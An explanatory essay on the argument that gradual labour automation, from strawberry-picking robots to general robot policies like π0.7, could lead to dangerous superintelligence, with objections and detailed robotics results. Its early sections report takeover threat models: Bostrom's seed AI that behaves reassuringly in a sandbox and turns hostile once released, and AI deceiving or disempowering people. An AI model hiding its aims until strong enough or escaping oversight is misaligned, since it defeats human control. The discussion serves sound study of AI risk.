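# The argument that gradual automation of labour leads to dangerous superintelligence, and the objections to it

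## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machines built for ordinary work could gradually become capable enough to endanger humanity. The argument starts with the automation of jobs such as fruit picking and ends with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all domains of thought. In most versions, the fruit-picking machine itself stays harmless, and the danger comes from what the same commercial process produces if it continues for long enough. Critics think that the process stalls before reaching superintelligence, or that people keep its results under control.

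The strawberry example comes from Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, who used it when Maureen Dowd interviewed him for Vanity Fair in the spring of 2017. O'Reilly Radar's *Strawberry Fields Forever* retells it in full. Someone sets an AI to pick strawberries, a job that looks very safe. The AI redesigns itself to pick more effectively, and may eventually work out that the largest possible harvest requires ending civilisation and planting the whole planet with strawberries. It bears no ill will towards anyone. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) sums up Musk's worry as AI destroying humanity by accident.

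In an essay that Salon reported on, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang replied that Musk had described a company. Chiang wrote that a picker that grows exponentially and wipes out its competitors until it has a monopoly does what every technology start-up would like to do. He suspected that technologists find the scenario believable because they are used to organisations that behave this way. He meant this as a criticism of Silicon Valley, but it also points to a gap in Musk's example, which includes nobody who builds the next model, sells it or decides to buy it.

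In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario in which AI improves over years and decades. Companies and armies use it in trains, cars, factory and household robots, and military vehicles. Mostly this goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck runs into oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace the accident to an error of judgement by the software. Some people call for tighter regulation. Others call for smarter systems with more common sense, and the industry has enough momentum that these get built. The smarter vehicles crash less, and the smarter military robots cause less collateral damage. People therefore conclude, with good data to support them, that smarter AI is safer.

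Meanwhile, a group of researchers is making progress on general machine intelligence. They keep their "seed AI", a system that can improve itself, in a sandbox (a sealed test environment), and its behaviour becomes more reassuring as they raise its intelligence. Anyone who still objects is now in a weak position. Earlier alarms about robots proved false, and the trend towards safety is clear. Large industries and many scientific careers depend on the work, researchers have been trying to reach this point for most of a century, and the system has passed its tests. The researchers release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, a change from cooperative to hostile behaviour once a system is strong enough to succeed.

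In Bostrom's story, a separate group builds the general system, which does not develop from any of the household robots. The robots contribute money, careers and a public habit of trusting smarter machines. Proof that a fruit-picking robot could never become a general intelligence would therefore not refute the story.

### Three readings of "step by step"

In Musk's example, all the steps happen inside one fruit-picking machine that improves by rewriting itself. No engineer, buyer or regulator has to do anything after it starts picking.

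Before the sandbox stage in Bostrom's story, companies release a series of products, each somewhat more capable than the last. Each step needs a human decision, and people decide to go ahead because the previous step went well. His story starts to resemble Musk's only when it reaches the seed AI.

Other authors describe an automated economy, in which no single machine or product matters very much. Tasks pass from people to machines a few at a time, in one trade after another, until little of importance depends on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present the purest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, even without a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated bid for power by AI systems. They call this loss gradual disempowerment.

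*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the same process with bank tellers. Cash machines did not put all tellers out of work, because the tellers had other tasks to move to. But suppose a cash machine could also manage the bank's IT systems, contribute to its strategy and advise its customers, for less than the staff cost. And suppose the same system could do equivalent work for research laboratories, newspapers and the government. It would then be hard to say what work the tellers could move to.

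Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also considers the automation of whole sectors, from agriculture to pharmaceuticals to finance. She expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for the rest. AI production includes chips, the factories that make them, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Her automated economy therefore also includes the self-improvement Musk describes, but across an industry rather than within one machine. Qureshi similarly expects AI to do AI research and development at some point.

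The word "gradual" has a further ambiguity. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, divides accounts of AI catastrophe into sudden takeovers and gradual scenarios, and puts Bostrom's book in the first group and Kulveit and colleagues in the second. Bostrom's placement looks odd, because his story advances slowly through trains and household robots. It makes sense if the division concerns how people lose control, since in his story they lose it abruptly at the end of that slow approach. Even so, Jedlička's gradual group is mixed. It includes a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves, constrained only by limited resources, and this is much closer to Musk than to Kulveit and colleagues.

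In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, one gradual and one sudden. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, until systems break down all at once. He considers both more realistic than the usual image of a single malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

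### What Musk and Pinker disagreed about

A narrow AI does one kind of task, such as finding and picking ripe strawberries. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. Musk made a similar distinction a year after the strawberry interview, and it somewhat weakens his own example.

In February 2018 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker said on the podcast Geek's Guide to the Galaxy that if Elon Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. Pinker also thought it hypocritical to warn about AI while selling so much of it (Schilling 2018, *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*). He added that Musk evidently did not expect his cars to start mowing down pedestrians (Morris 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*). Musk replied on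 Twitter that Pinker had failed to distinguish "functional/narrow AI", such as a car, from general AI, which he said has a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function is the rule a system uses to score outcomes. Musk did not explain what "open-ended" meant, but presumably he meant that no outcome counts as good enough to stop at.

By that standard, a strawberry picker belongs in the same category as the car, since it has a camera, an arm and one job. Schilling describes narrow AI as software that may learn to do its task better but cannot change its objective, and she gives voice assistants and search engines as examples. Musk's picker still fits this description when it destroys civilisation, because it is trying to maximise strawberries. But it now pursues that objective by many more means, which require it to understand land, governments,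 weapons and its own program. The example's only explanation for how it gained this understanding is that the AI "redesigns itself".

This makes the self-improving machine the weakest of the three readings. It assumes that a narrow AI can become a general one, which is the point in dispute, and Musk treated the gap between them as enormous when the machine was a car. The example avoids this problem if the picker ran on a general AI from the start, but then it describes a general AI with a badly chosen goal, and the fruit picking no longer matters.

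The product line and the automated economy do not have this problem, or not in the same form. Engineers can replace the narrow program with a general-purpose model, so a farmer's next machine may have only its brand name in common with the old one. It is an open question whether they will do this and whether it would work, but the argument does not depend on a picker making the change by itself.

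Pinker did not accept the distinction. When editors put it to him in April, in Quillette's *Steven Pinker* (2018), he answered that general AI did not exist and was "probably an incoherent concept", because intelligence only makes sense relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. A system that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be "artificially stupid", in his view, and no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge. He gave the longer version of the case in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which comes from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Intelligence there is a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of its own domain, and the driving, captioning and game-playing programs of the 2010s are idiot savants that cannot leap to problems outside their set-up. (Pinker also wrote that he knew of no project to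 build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. That remark has dated: Qureshi, who uses the term for systems that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks or at least the most valuable ones, describes it as what the leading AI companies are trying to make.)

Pinker and Bostrom describe AI development in very similar ways. Engineers improve AI in increments, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety. Pinker takes this as the reason not to worry. The researchers in Bostrom's story do the same, but they wrongly assume that because weaker systems were safe, one strong enough to behave differently will be safe too. Pinker and Bostrom can therefore disagree about the next system even if they agree about every existing one.

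### The five premises

The full argument has five premises. The premises also use the term "agent", which means a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

1. Generality. Systems for single jobs give way to systems for many. The strawberry picker's successor also prunes and packs, and eventually the model that controls it can do the farm's accounts.
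2. Autonomy. People give these systems longer and less supervised work. A farmer who used to check every tray lets the machine plan the day's picking, and later the season. By then it is an agent.
3. Acceleration. The automated work comes to include making robots and AI, and progress continues past the human level. Many authors expect an intelligence explosion at this stage, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability that results from AI improving AI.
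4. Danger. The resulting systems act against human interests, or they displace human control without acting against anyone.
5. No timely stop. People do not see the danger soon enough, or they see it and fail to halt or reverse the process.

The full argument, from harvesting robots to a superintelligence that endangers humanity, needs all five. Other versions need fewer or put them in a different order.

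In Musk's example, acceleration comes first and leads to generality, because the picker becomes general by redesigning itself. In Bostrom's story, a dedicated research project produces the generality, and the system gains autonomy all at once, when the researchers let it out of the sandbox. Most of his detail explains why nobody stops in time. The false alarms, the safety record, the invested industries, the researchers' excitement and the good test results all give sensible people reasons to go ahead.

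The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not require an intelligence explosion. It does require machines that outcompete people in almost every role, so it keeps the part of the acceleration premise about progress past the human level, but that progress can be arbitrarily slow. The danger they describe is the displacement of human control, which can happen even if the machines have no hostile aims.

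Cotra's argument depends almost entirely on the acceleration premise. At the end of her sequence, people would be worse than useless for any physical goal with a measurable outcome, every country would depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world "if they wanted to". That condition leaves the danger premise open, because someone could accept her whole forecast of automation and still think, as Pinker does, that intelligence doesn't bring a will to power.

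Serious harm is possible even if hardly any of the premises hold. Qureshi points out that an AI which is good at biotechnology and little else might help people design dangerous pathogens, however much human oversight it needed. This would take only a capable tool and a person who means harm, without a general system, an agent or any acceleration. Qureshi also thinks that AI systems could deceive and undermine people in a society that automation had not broadly transformed. In Qureshi's view, widespread automation makes such risks worse, because systems that already hold crucial roles in the economy have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people, and because automated science might produce new weapons faster than protections against them.

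The premises also depend on one another, especially those about acceleration and the lack of a timely stop. If AI changes the world slowly, people have longer to notice problems and respond. Qureshi accepts this and writes that slow or modest change would be a sign of lower risk, though not of zero risk. An objection to acceleration therefore weakens both premises. It is much less effective against Kulveit and colleagues, who think that people could lose control so gradually that it never looks like an emergency.

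## What harvesting robots can do, and why getting better at one task has a limit

Musk's hypothetical picker becomes dangerous by getting better and better at picking strawberries. Engineers have spent more than a decade improving real fruit-picking robots, and many publish what they changed and how much it helped.

The machines are still slower than people on most crops. AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*, published before the 2026 season, names eight companies in the strawberry business and puts most of them at the trial stage. Fieldwork Robotics, which makes a raspberry picker, planned to begin two years of trials on English farms in June 2026 and hopes to run fleets from 2027, according to FreshPlaza's *Fieldwork Robotics secures £3 million to scale autonomous harvesting*. FreshPlaza's *UK strawberry harvesting robots win research award* reports that the jam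 maker Wilkin & Sons, at Tiptree in Essex, already uses strawberry robots from the University of Essex. But in October, Dorn (2026) wrote in *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* that robots at Tiptree still cannot harvest as quickly as people.

### The picking cycle

Most of these robots pick one fruit at a time. Each time, the robot detects a fruit, judges its ripeness, plans a path for the arm, grasps the fruit, detaches it and places it in a container.

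A harvesting robot detects fruit with a camera that records colour and depth. A neural network trained on hand-labelled photographs finds the fruit in the colour image, and the depth image gives the fruit's position. This fails when leaves hide the fruit. In Ag Alert's *On the Record*, the agricultural engineer Stavros Vougioukas calls foliage the greatest challenge apart from speed, because a robot cannot harvest the 30% of fruit that its cameras cannot see. *CLASP* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a blueberry robot's fixed camera had a view of only 29 of the 72 clusters surveyed.

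Judging ripeness is easier than finding the fruit. The blueberry detector confused ripe and unripe berries only about 3% of the time, but it missed 20% of the ripe ones. The gripper, which pulls berries off with two soft rolling bands, also does some of the sorting. A ripe blueberry comes off its stem at a pull of about 0.66 newtons and an unripe one at about 2.47 newtons, so a force in between can remove the ripe berries and leave the others.

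Next, the software has to find a route to the fruit. Depth cameras sometimes record stray points in empty air. *Development of a Tomato Harvesting Robot* (Kuga, Yokoue and colleagues, 2026) found that these points create imaginary obstacles, which may prevent the planner from finding a path. The dual-arm apple robot in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) has safety software that keeps each arm within its joint limits but doesn't account for branches, which can push an apple aside before the arm arrives or knock it loose on the way back.

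The apple robot grasps with a soft suction cup. The arm stops 10 cm short of the apple, turns on the vacuum and sweeps slowly forward for one second, so the cup can catch the fruit anywhere along that line. It then rotates the cup 180 degrees, because twisting breaks the stem with less force than pulling. A leaf between the cup and the apple is enough to ruin the seal. Robots that cut the stem need more precision. *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) reports 17 failures in 47 attempts on an indoor test row, and in 13 of them the cutter missed the stem by a small vertical distance.

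A robot can bruise fruit while grasping, detaching or placing it. Zhu and colleagues' robot drops its apples onto foam. In a sample of 297, 91.2% kept the highest US grade, compared with 98.0% of apples that people picked and then sent through the same machinery. In a separate sample that spent a month in cold storage, 2.4% to 4.9% of the robot's apples had bruises, compared with 1.3% of hand-picked ones. About a third of the robot's apples had also lost their stems.

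Small errors add up over the picking cycle. Kuga and colleagues write that a pick generally fails when the arm's positioning error plus the recognition error exceeds what the gripper can tolerate. The risk of failure also accumulates across steps, so a robot that succeeds 95% of the time at each of six independent steps completes about 74% of its picks (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

### Field results, and fruit per hour

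Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries* describes a robot that improved mainly because of a fan. The researchers visited farms and noticed that people sweep the leaves aside before they pick. They put air tubes next to the robot's silicone fingers to blow the leaves away, and the share of ripe fruit it picked rose from 58% to 74%.

| Robot | Where | What counts as a success | Result |
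|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry (Washington State University) | Open field | Picking a ripe berry | 58% without fan, 74% with fan |
| Apple (Zhu and colleagues) | Two commercial orchards | One arm cycle that delivers an apple | 80.0% of 1,738 cycles |
| Tomato (Kuga and colleagues) | Commercial greenhouse | Cutting and collecting a target tomato | 45% of 159 tomatoes |
| Blueberry (Xia and colleagues) | Research farm | Grasping a cluster | 23 of 25 clusters |

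The blueberry robot had the highest success rate but also the easiest test, since it only had to grasp the cluster. When the researchers lined up the gripper by hand, it picked 32 berries a minute, 90% of them ripe, compared with 55 a minute, 98% of them ripe, for a person. The tomato robot got its suction pad onto 68% of the fruit but lost many of those at the cutting stage.

The apple figures come from 195 harvesting positions that the researchers selected after excluding stops where they were still calibrating. An arm took 7.53 seconds per cycle on average. An earlier version in Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot*, also scored about 80%, but that figure includes apples that took several attempts. The newer robot is therefore better than the matching percentages suggest, though it is hard to say by how much.

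The Washington State robot takes about 20 seconds to pick a strawberry. A person takes five or six seconds, according to *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. If both work without pausing or spending time moving between plants, and the robot gets one berry into the box every 20 seconds, it picks 180 berries an hour and the person picks 600 to 720. Replacing one person would then take between three and four robots. If the 20 seconds is instead the time per attempt, and 26% of attempts fail, the robot picks about 133 berries an hour.

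The researchers are aiming for seven seconds per berry, or 514 berries an hour. At that speed a robot would pick about as much in ten hours as a person picks in eight. Unless its success rate also rose, it would still leave a quarter of the crop on the plants.

Some makers say they have already passed this point. Adham Ghazali, a co-founder of DailyRobotics, told AgFunderNews that his company's two-armed machine picks two to three times as fast as a person, at around 30 kg an hour with about 4% bruising. If a strawberry weighs 25 g, that is 1,200 berries an hour, about twice the rate of ASME's human picker. These are the company's own figures, from before its planned commercial launch in April 2026. The start-up Tortuga made a similar claim in the Los Angeles Times' *California’s strawberry fields may not be forever. Could robots help?* (2022), saying its robots were close to picking as many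 berries as people, with 95% accuracy. The grower paying for the work agreed, but human crews still picked what the robots had left.

### How engineers improve a picker

More data mainly improves the robot's vision. Xia and colleagues photographed blueberries over four seasons and labelled the berries in 712 images, so that their detector would work across different varieties, cameras and lighting.

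Robots can also learn movements from data. In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through many picks, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from the camera images. *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026) uses this method to teach a cheap arm to reach, grasp, twist and pull, without separate programs for detection and planning. *Learning to Pick* (2025) applies it to strawberries that grow in dense clusters, where older methods perform poorly because they depend on a precise model of the scene.

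Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with trial and error. The program tries out movements, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that score higher under a rule that engineers wrote. This can produce movements that no human demonstrator would have thought of. Bashir, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it for strawberries, and *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026) uses it for the sub-task of reaching a lettuce safely. But success in a simulator may not carry over to real plants. The bell pepper robot succeeded 92.3% of the time in simulation, but in only 30 of 47 attempts on the indoor row.

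Better hardware often helps as much as better software. Kuga and colleagues worked on the arm's mounting, the depth filtering and the gripper together, and their success rate on artificial tomato bunches rose from 24% to 71%. In a real greenhouse, it was 45%.

That project also included something a little like Musk's picker that "redesigns itself". A search program tried about 200 settings for each of four arm layouts and kept those that let the arm reach the most tomatoes. The best layout could reach 42 of the 43 test positions (97.7%). But engineers drew the four layouts, chose the six numbers the program could vary, and supplied the 43 positions. The program could not propose a fifth layout or a different test.

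The blueberry gripper adjusts itself while it works. Fifty times a second, it updates a running average of the current in each finger motor:

new average = 0.97 × old average + 0.03 × latest reading

If the current rises more than 35 milliamps above that average, the finger opens slightly. The average changes all day, but the formula and constants the engineers chose stay the same.

None of these methods lets the robot rewrite its own learning procedure. Training can change millions of numbers inside a neural network, but people choose the training program, the data and the scoring method, and decide when to install the result.

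The goal stays fixed too. Zhu and colleagues wrote their robot's goal in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The formula for each arm is G(Det → ◊Rel), which means that whenever the system detects an apple and assigns it to the arm, the arm must eventually release that apple into the collector. An orchard with no apples satisfies this goal. The formula doesn't include the number of apples, so planting more trees wouldn't satisfy it any better.

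A picking robot trained by reinforcement learning to earn a point per berry would be somewhat closer to Musk's example, since more berries would always mean a higher score. It could still act only by moving its arm, and it would have trained only on simulated plants. It might find an odd way to pick that its engineers disliked, but taking over farmland would require abilities that its training neither included nor rewarded.

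### The ceiling on a better picker

There is also an economic reason to doubt that a picking robot would keep getting smarter. Once a robot picks nearly all the ripe fruit, undamaged and at low cost, more intelligence earns the grower almost nothing. Further improvement can be worth at most the value of the fruit still lost plus the remaining cost of picking.

Agriculture in the Classroom's *Role of Labor Strawberry Farm Example*, a teaching sheet, puts the yield of one acre at 4,100 trays a year, which sell for $13 each and bring in $53,300. Raising the share picked from 74% to 99% would therefore be worth about $13,300 an acre, while going from 99% to 100% would be worth $533 at most. A robot also can't save more in wages than the farm pays. The sheet puts all labour at $25,000 an acre, while Ghazali says that picking alone can cost $43,000 in California.

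Today's robots are well below this limit. Delbridge (2021), in *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology*, concluded that robotic harvesting was not yet profitable for large growers, and that its profitability depended critically on speed and accuracy. Vougioukas makes the same point about a machine that costs a quarter of a million dollars and works only as fast as one or two people. So growers have good reason to pay for better robots for years to come. Those robots would need to pick each berry faster and see better behind the leaves, and they can improve a great deal at both without learning anything about the world beyond the row of plants.

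### The awkward cases

The reply is that the last few per cent of cases are different in kind. They include oddly shaped plants, storms, broken parts and people who walk into the row. A robot would need much broader competence to handle all of these than to pick well on a normal day.

The ceiling argument also understates how much these cases matter, because it is mostly about the number of berries involved. Ghazali says that one operator can manage up to eight of his robots. Suppose each makes 600 picks an hour, and one pick in a hundred ends in a stoppage that needs a person. The operator then faces 48 stoppages an hour, which is too many for one person to handle. At one in a thousand, there are about five. The amount of fruit picked barely changes, but the grower can run the machines with one operator instead of a crew.

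The apple robot still needs people for much of this work. An operator drives the tractor and adjusts the platform at every stop. If the robot gets no position reading from a joint for half a second, it makes an emergency stop, and someone has to move the arms by hand to a safe position before it can restart. On the safety of people in the row, Kuga and colleagues note that agricultural robots do not yet have their own safety requirements.

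Still, engineers can deal with many awkward cases one at a time. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) describes a robot that recognises about 90% of the times it has grasped nothing or an unripe berry. When a berry has slipped out of its grip, the robot abandons the cycle, which saves about four seconds. In *Thinking before picking*, Sandle (2026) reports on robots that estimate their chance of success before they reach for a fruit. Both abilities are useful, and neither requires a general understanding of farms.

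Growers can also make difficult cases less common. Strawberries grown on raised tables hang below the leaves, where a simple robot can reach them. An earlier apple robot from Zhu's group succeeded 82.4% of the time in a well-pruned orchard and 65.2% in a dense one, and Xia and colleagues point out that it used the same detector in both. Pruning may cost a grower less than a more capable robot.

Some cases will remain that nobody listed in advance, and the reply is convincing for these. A grower would pay for a robot that could work out what to do about a fallen trellis. But demand for broad competence doesn't show that a single machine could gain it by improving itself. A robot stopped by a fallen trellis can't use the problem to develop a new ability, so somebody has to build the next version.

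That next version can draw on work from far outside farming. Zhu and colleagues' earlier robot used a custom program to outline apples. They replaced it with a fine-tuned version of EfficientViT-SAM, a vision model that other researchers had built to outline all kinds of objects. The robot became more capable because its engineers installed part of a more general system, and they could in principle do the same with the program that moves the arm.

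## From one task to many

Zhu and colleagues gave their apple robot a general vision model to find fruit, but its movements still came from a program written for apples. For the generality premise to hold, the movements must come from a general system too. A strawberry picker would then run on a robot policy, a learned program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Another company would have trained that policy on laundry, dishes and cardboard boxes. Such policies now exist, and experiments partly show how well they handle jobs outside their training. Since the machine translation projects of the 1950s, people have disputed whether this kind of progress ever adds up to general intelligence.

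### How a vision-language-action model works

The leading design for a general robot policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers start with a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from huge numbers of pictures and texts and can answer questions about an image. They attach a smaller network that outputs movements, and train the two on recordings of robots at work.

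*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. The part that handles language and images is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The part that outputs movements has another 860 million.

The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with a few earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives a prompt describing the task. The movement network starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these, then the model computes a new sequence from fresh images.

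Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to maximise, on average over the recordings,

log π_θ(next movements | recent images and joint positions, prompt)

Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to the movements the robot actually made in the recording. The formula doesn't refer to any particular task. Recordings of shirt folding and espresso making differ only in their images, movements and prompts, so one network can learn from both. Engineers could add strawberry picking without changing the training procedure.

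Many of the recordings show slow, clumsy or failed attempts, and a model that imitated all of them would learn bad habits. Physical Intelligence therefore labels recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The prompt can also contain a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters creates from the current camera view and the next instruction.

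### Why one model might replace many

Part of the reason is cost. Suppose a specialist robot policy costs F to develop, while a general one costs G to train and then f to adapt to each job. For n jobs, the general policy is cheaper when G + nf < nF, or n > G/(F − f). With invented figures of $500 million for the general policy, $10 million for each specialist and $2 million for each adaptation, the general policy is cheaper from the 63rd job onward. Strawberry picking alone would never justify the expense. A company that also sells to kitchens, warehouses and laundries might have enough jobs to justify it, and growers of minor crops could then have robots that nobody would have built just for them.

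General training can also make the policy better at unfamiliar jobs, which matters more for the argument. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the most varied data did much worse on short tasks for which the company had collected no recordings.

They also trained versions on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. The policy kept improving as they added worse recordings if these were labelled for speed and quality, but could get worse if they weren't. A company with many robots can therefore train on almost everything its robots do, including their failures, while a project that only picks berries has no comparable supply of data.

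π0.7 also did well against specialists on their own tasks. Physical Intelligence had already used reinforcement learning to train separate policies for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The general model matched their success rates with no extra training for each task, and it got through laundry and boxes faster. However, it had learned partly from recordings of those specialists. A version that had seen no recordings of earlier policies at work did significantly worse. So somebody may still have to build a good strawberry picker before a general model can pick strawberries equally well.

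### What π0.7 did without practice

In the most impressive result, π0.7 used the generated pictures as a guide to fold T-shirts on the UR5e system, which has two long, heavy industrial arms, and succeeded 80% of the time. Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data on that system, and most of its folding data came from a small two-armed robot. People steering the small robot often tilted its gripper to pin the fabric against the table. π0.7 brought the larger robot's gripper straight down, which suits its arms better, so it can't have got the whole technique by replaying a folding demonstration.

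For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who had also folded shirts only with other robots, tried the same job on the same arms and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had three attempts each and no warm-up, and would presumably have done far better with their own hands. The result suggests that π0.7 adapted to the unfamiliar robot about as well as a skilled operator does on a first try, which is still impressive for a policy with no folding data from that robot.

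Other tests checked whether the model followed instructions that contradicted its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers told π0.7 to do the opposite, and it did this much better than the company's earlier models.

The robot had more trouble with an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when told only to load a sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job but never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken steps to give the instructions, and the robot could do the task without a person.

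The company had not deliberately collected any recordings of this task, but after a long search its researchers found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and more relevant material in a public data set. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data it is hard to say which tasks are new. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a user who can get a new job done by asking for it doesn't care whether the robot invented the movements or recombined old ones. That is fair as far as usefulness goes, but the distinction matters more for predicting what a future model could do, because recombination is limited by the movements the model has already learned.

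π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. These figures come from the developer, which chose the tasks, ran the trials and scored them. None of the tests involved a growing plant. The hardware would also be awkward on a farm, because the policy runs on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and the image generator needs four more to produce a picture in 1.25 seconds.

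### Language models at the controls

Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Drives Reuse*, instead have a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write short Python programs that call ready-made skills like "pick" and "move to". No network learns to output movements. The skills work in metres, and separate software converts their commands for each robot. If a grasp fails, the program can stop before trying to place the object, and the language model then writes another program using the error report or a new camera image.

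The skills also come from language models. The library starts empty, and the system attempts simulated tasks in batches of 150 runs. After each batch, a language model diagnoses the failures and proposes changes to the code. The system keeps a change if it helps with at least one of the tasks checked and harms none, or if it leaves success unchanged but saves steps. In the run with Astra, the system kept 12 of 31 proposed changes.

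This system is closer than the orchard robots to Musk's picker that "redesigns itself", because it rewrites some of the code it runs on. But it doesn't change the language model, and people supply the tasks and the tests of success. The safeguard against harmful changes is also imperfect. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, success on one set of unseen kitchen tasks fell from 23.75% to 17.5% after a second round of revisions, then recovered to only 21.25%.

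The researchers compared their system with three VLAs, among other methods. One, OpenVLA-OFT, had a version for only one of the benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO, where it succeeded 47% of the time. The table covers the other two, X-VLA and Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5, and gives success rates on new tasks and on familiar tasks in new scenes.

| Simulated benchmark | π0.5 | X-VLA | Astra with learned skills |
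|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO (one arm at a table) | 59% | 96% | 86% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 46% | 10% | 89% |
| RoboCasa365 (mobile robot in a kitchen) | 11% | no version available | 38% |

X-VLA's scores are a reason to be careful about calling a system "general". The same design scored 96% on one benchmark and 10% on another, even though a separate version was trained for each. Astra used one skill library for all three benchmarks, but its kitchen score is still poor, and the comparison leaves out π0.7.

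Wang and colleagues also had other language models write the programs, while keeping the skills and robots the same. These robots had not been used to build the skill library. Success ranged from 24.7% with MiniMax M3.1 Flash to 67.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. If the choice of language model also makes a large difference outside the laboratory, a robot could become more capable because a software company released a better model.

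This may not hold on physical robots, because all these tests took place in simulation. Real cameras give noisy images and real objects slip. The bell pepper robot did far worse on its indoor row than in its simulator. Wang and colleagues leave physical trials to future work.

### Two tests with fruit

Few researchers have tested general models on fruit picking, and the results so far are poor. In *From Vision to Harvest*, Inukollu, Zaman and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models photographs of real apple and citrus orchards and had them plan picking for a multi-armed robot. No robot carried out the plans. GPT-5.5-Pro placed a picking point within a metre of 99.3% of the citrus fruits, but within 25 cm of only 6.7%. The fruits are 6 to 10 cm wide, so an arm that followed the plan would usually miss them.

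These numbers need some caution because the results table lists one model as getting within 25 cm of more apples than it got within a metre of, which is impossible. The general pattern is more believable. The researchers found that the models could often locate fruit roughly and were worst at judging its distance from the camera.

Distance was also the problem in a test with a real robot arm. In *HarvestPoint-ACT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) hung artificial oranges on an artificial tree and compared five learned policies, all trained on the same 100 demonstrations by a person steering the arm. The four standard policies reached the chosen orange in 76% to 84% of their 25 attempts each, but never picked it because the gripper always closed before its fingers touched the fruit. The researchers' own policy picked the orange in 22 of 25 attempts, or 88%.

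The specialist's win is less clear than it looks, because only one of the four losing policies, SmolVLA, was a general model. SmolVLA is a small open VLA that had broad training on other tasks before the orange task. Two of the other losing policies were versions of ACT, a common method for imitating demonstrations, and the third used another imitation method called Diffusion Policy. The winning policy was also ACT, with one extra input.

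That input consists of eight numbers. Three give the direction and distance from the gripper to the point where it should close, and three give that point's position. The other two indicate whether the estimate is fresh and how reliable it is. To produce these numbers, the researchers trained a detector on 693 images in which people had marked the fruit and the best place to grasp it, and combined its output with readings from a depth camera. The other policies received the colour image and the gripper's position, but no measurement of the distance to the orange. The researchers attribute the early closing to this missing measurement.

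The test therefore shows that measuring distance is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether general training helps. An engineer could give the same eight numbers to a VLA. More cameras might also help, since two views of an orange contain information about its distance that a single view lacks. π0.7 normally has a front camera as well as its wrist cameras.

The set-up also limits what the result shows. There were only four arrangements of fruit. The oranges stood out clearly from the leaves, and magnets held them on, so each came off with the same force and none could bruise. A score of 0 out of 25 doesn't prove that a policy always fails, because one with a true success rate of 11% would get that score about one time in twenty. The paper also states a limit of 10 seconds per attempt but an average of 21.5 seconds for the winner's successful picks, and doesn't explain how both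 can be true.

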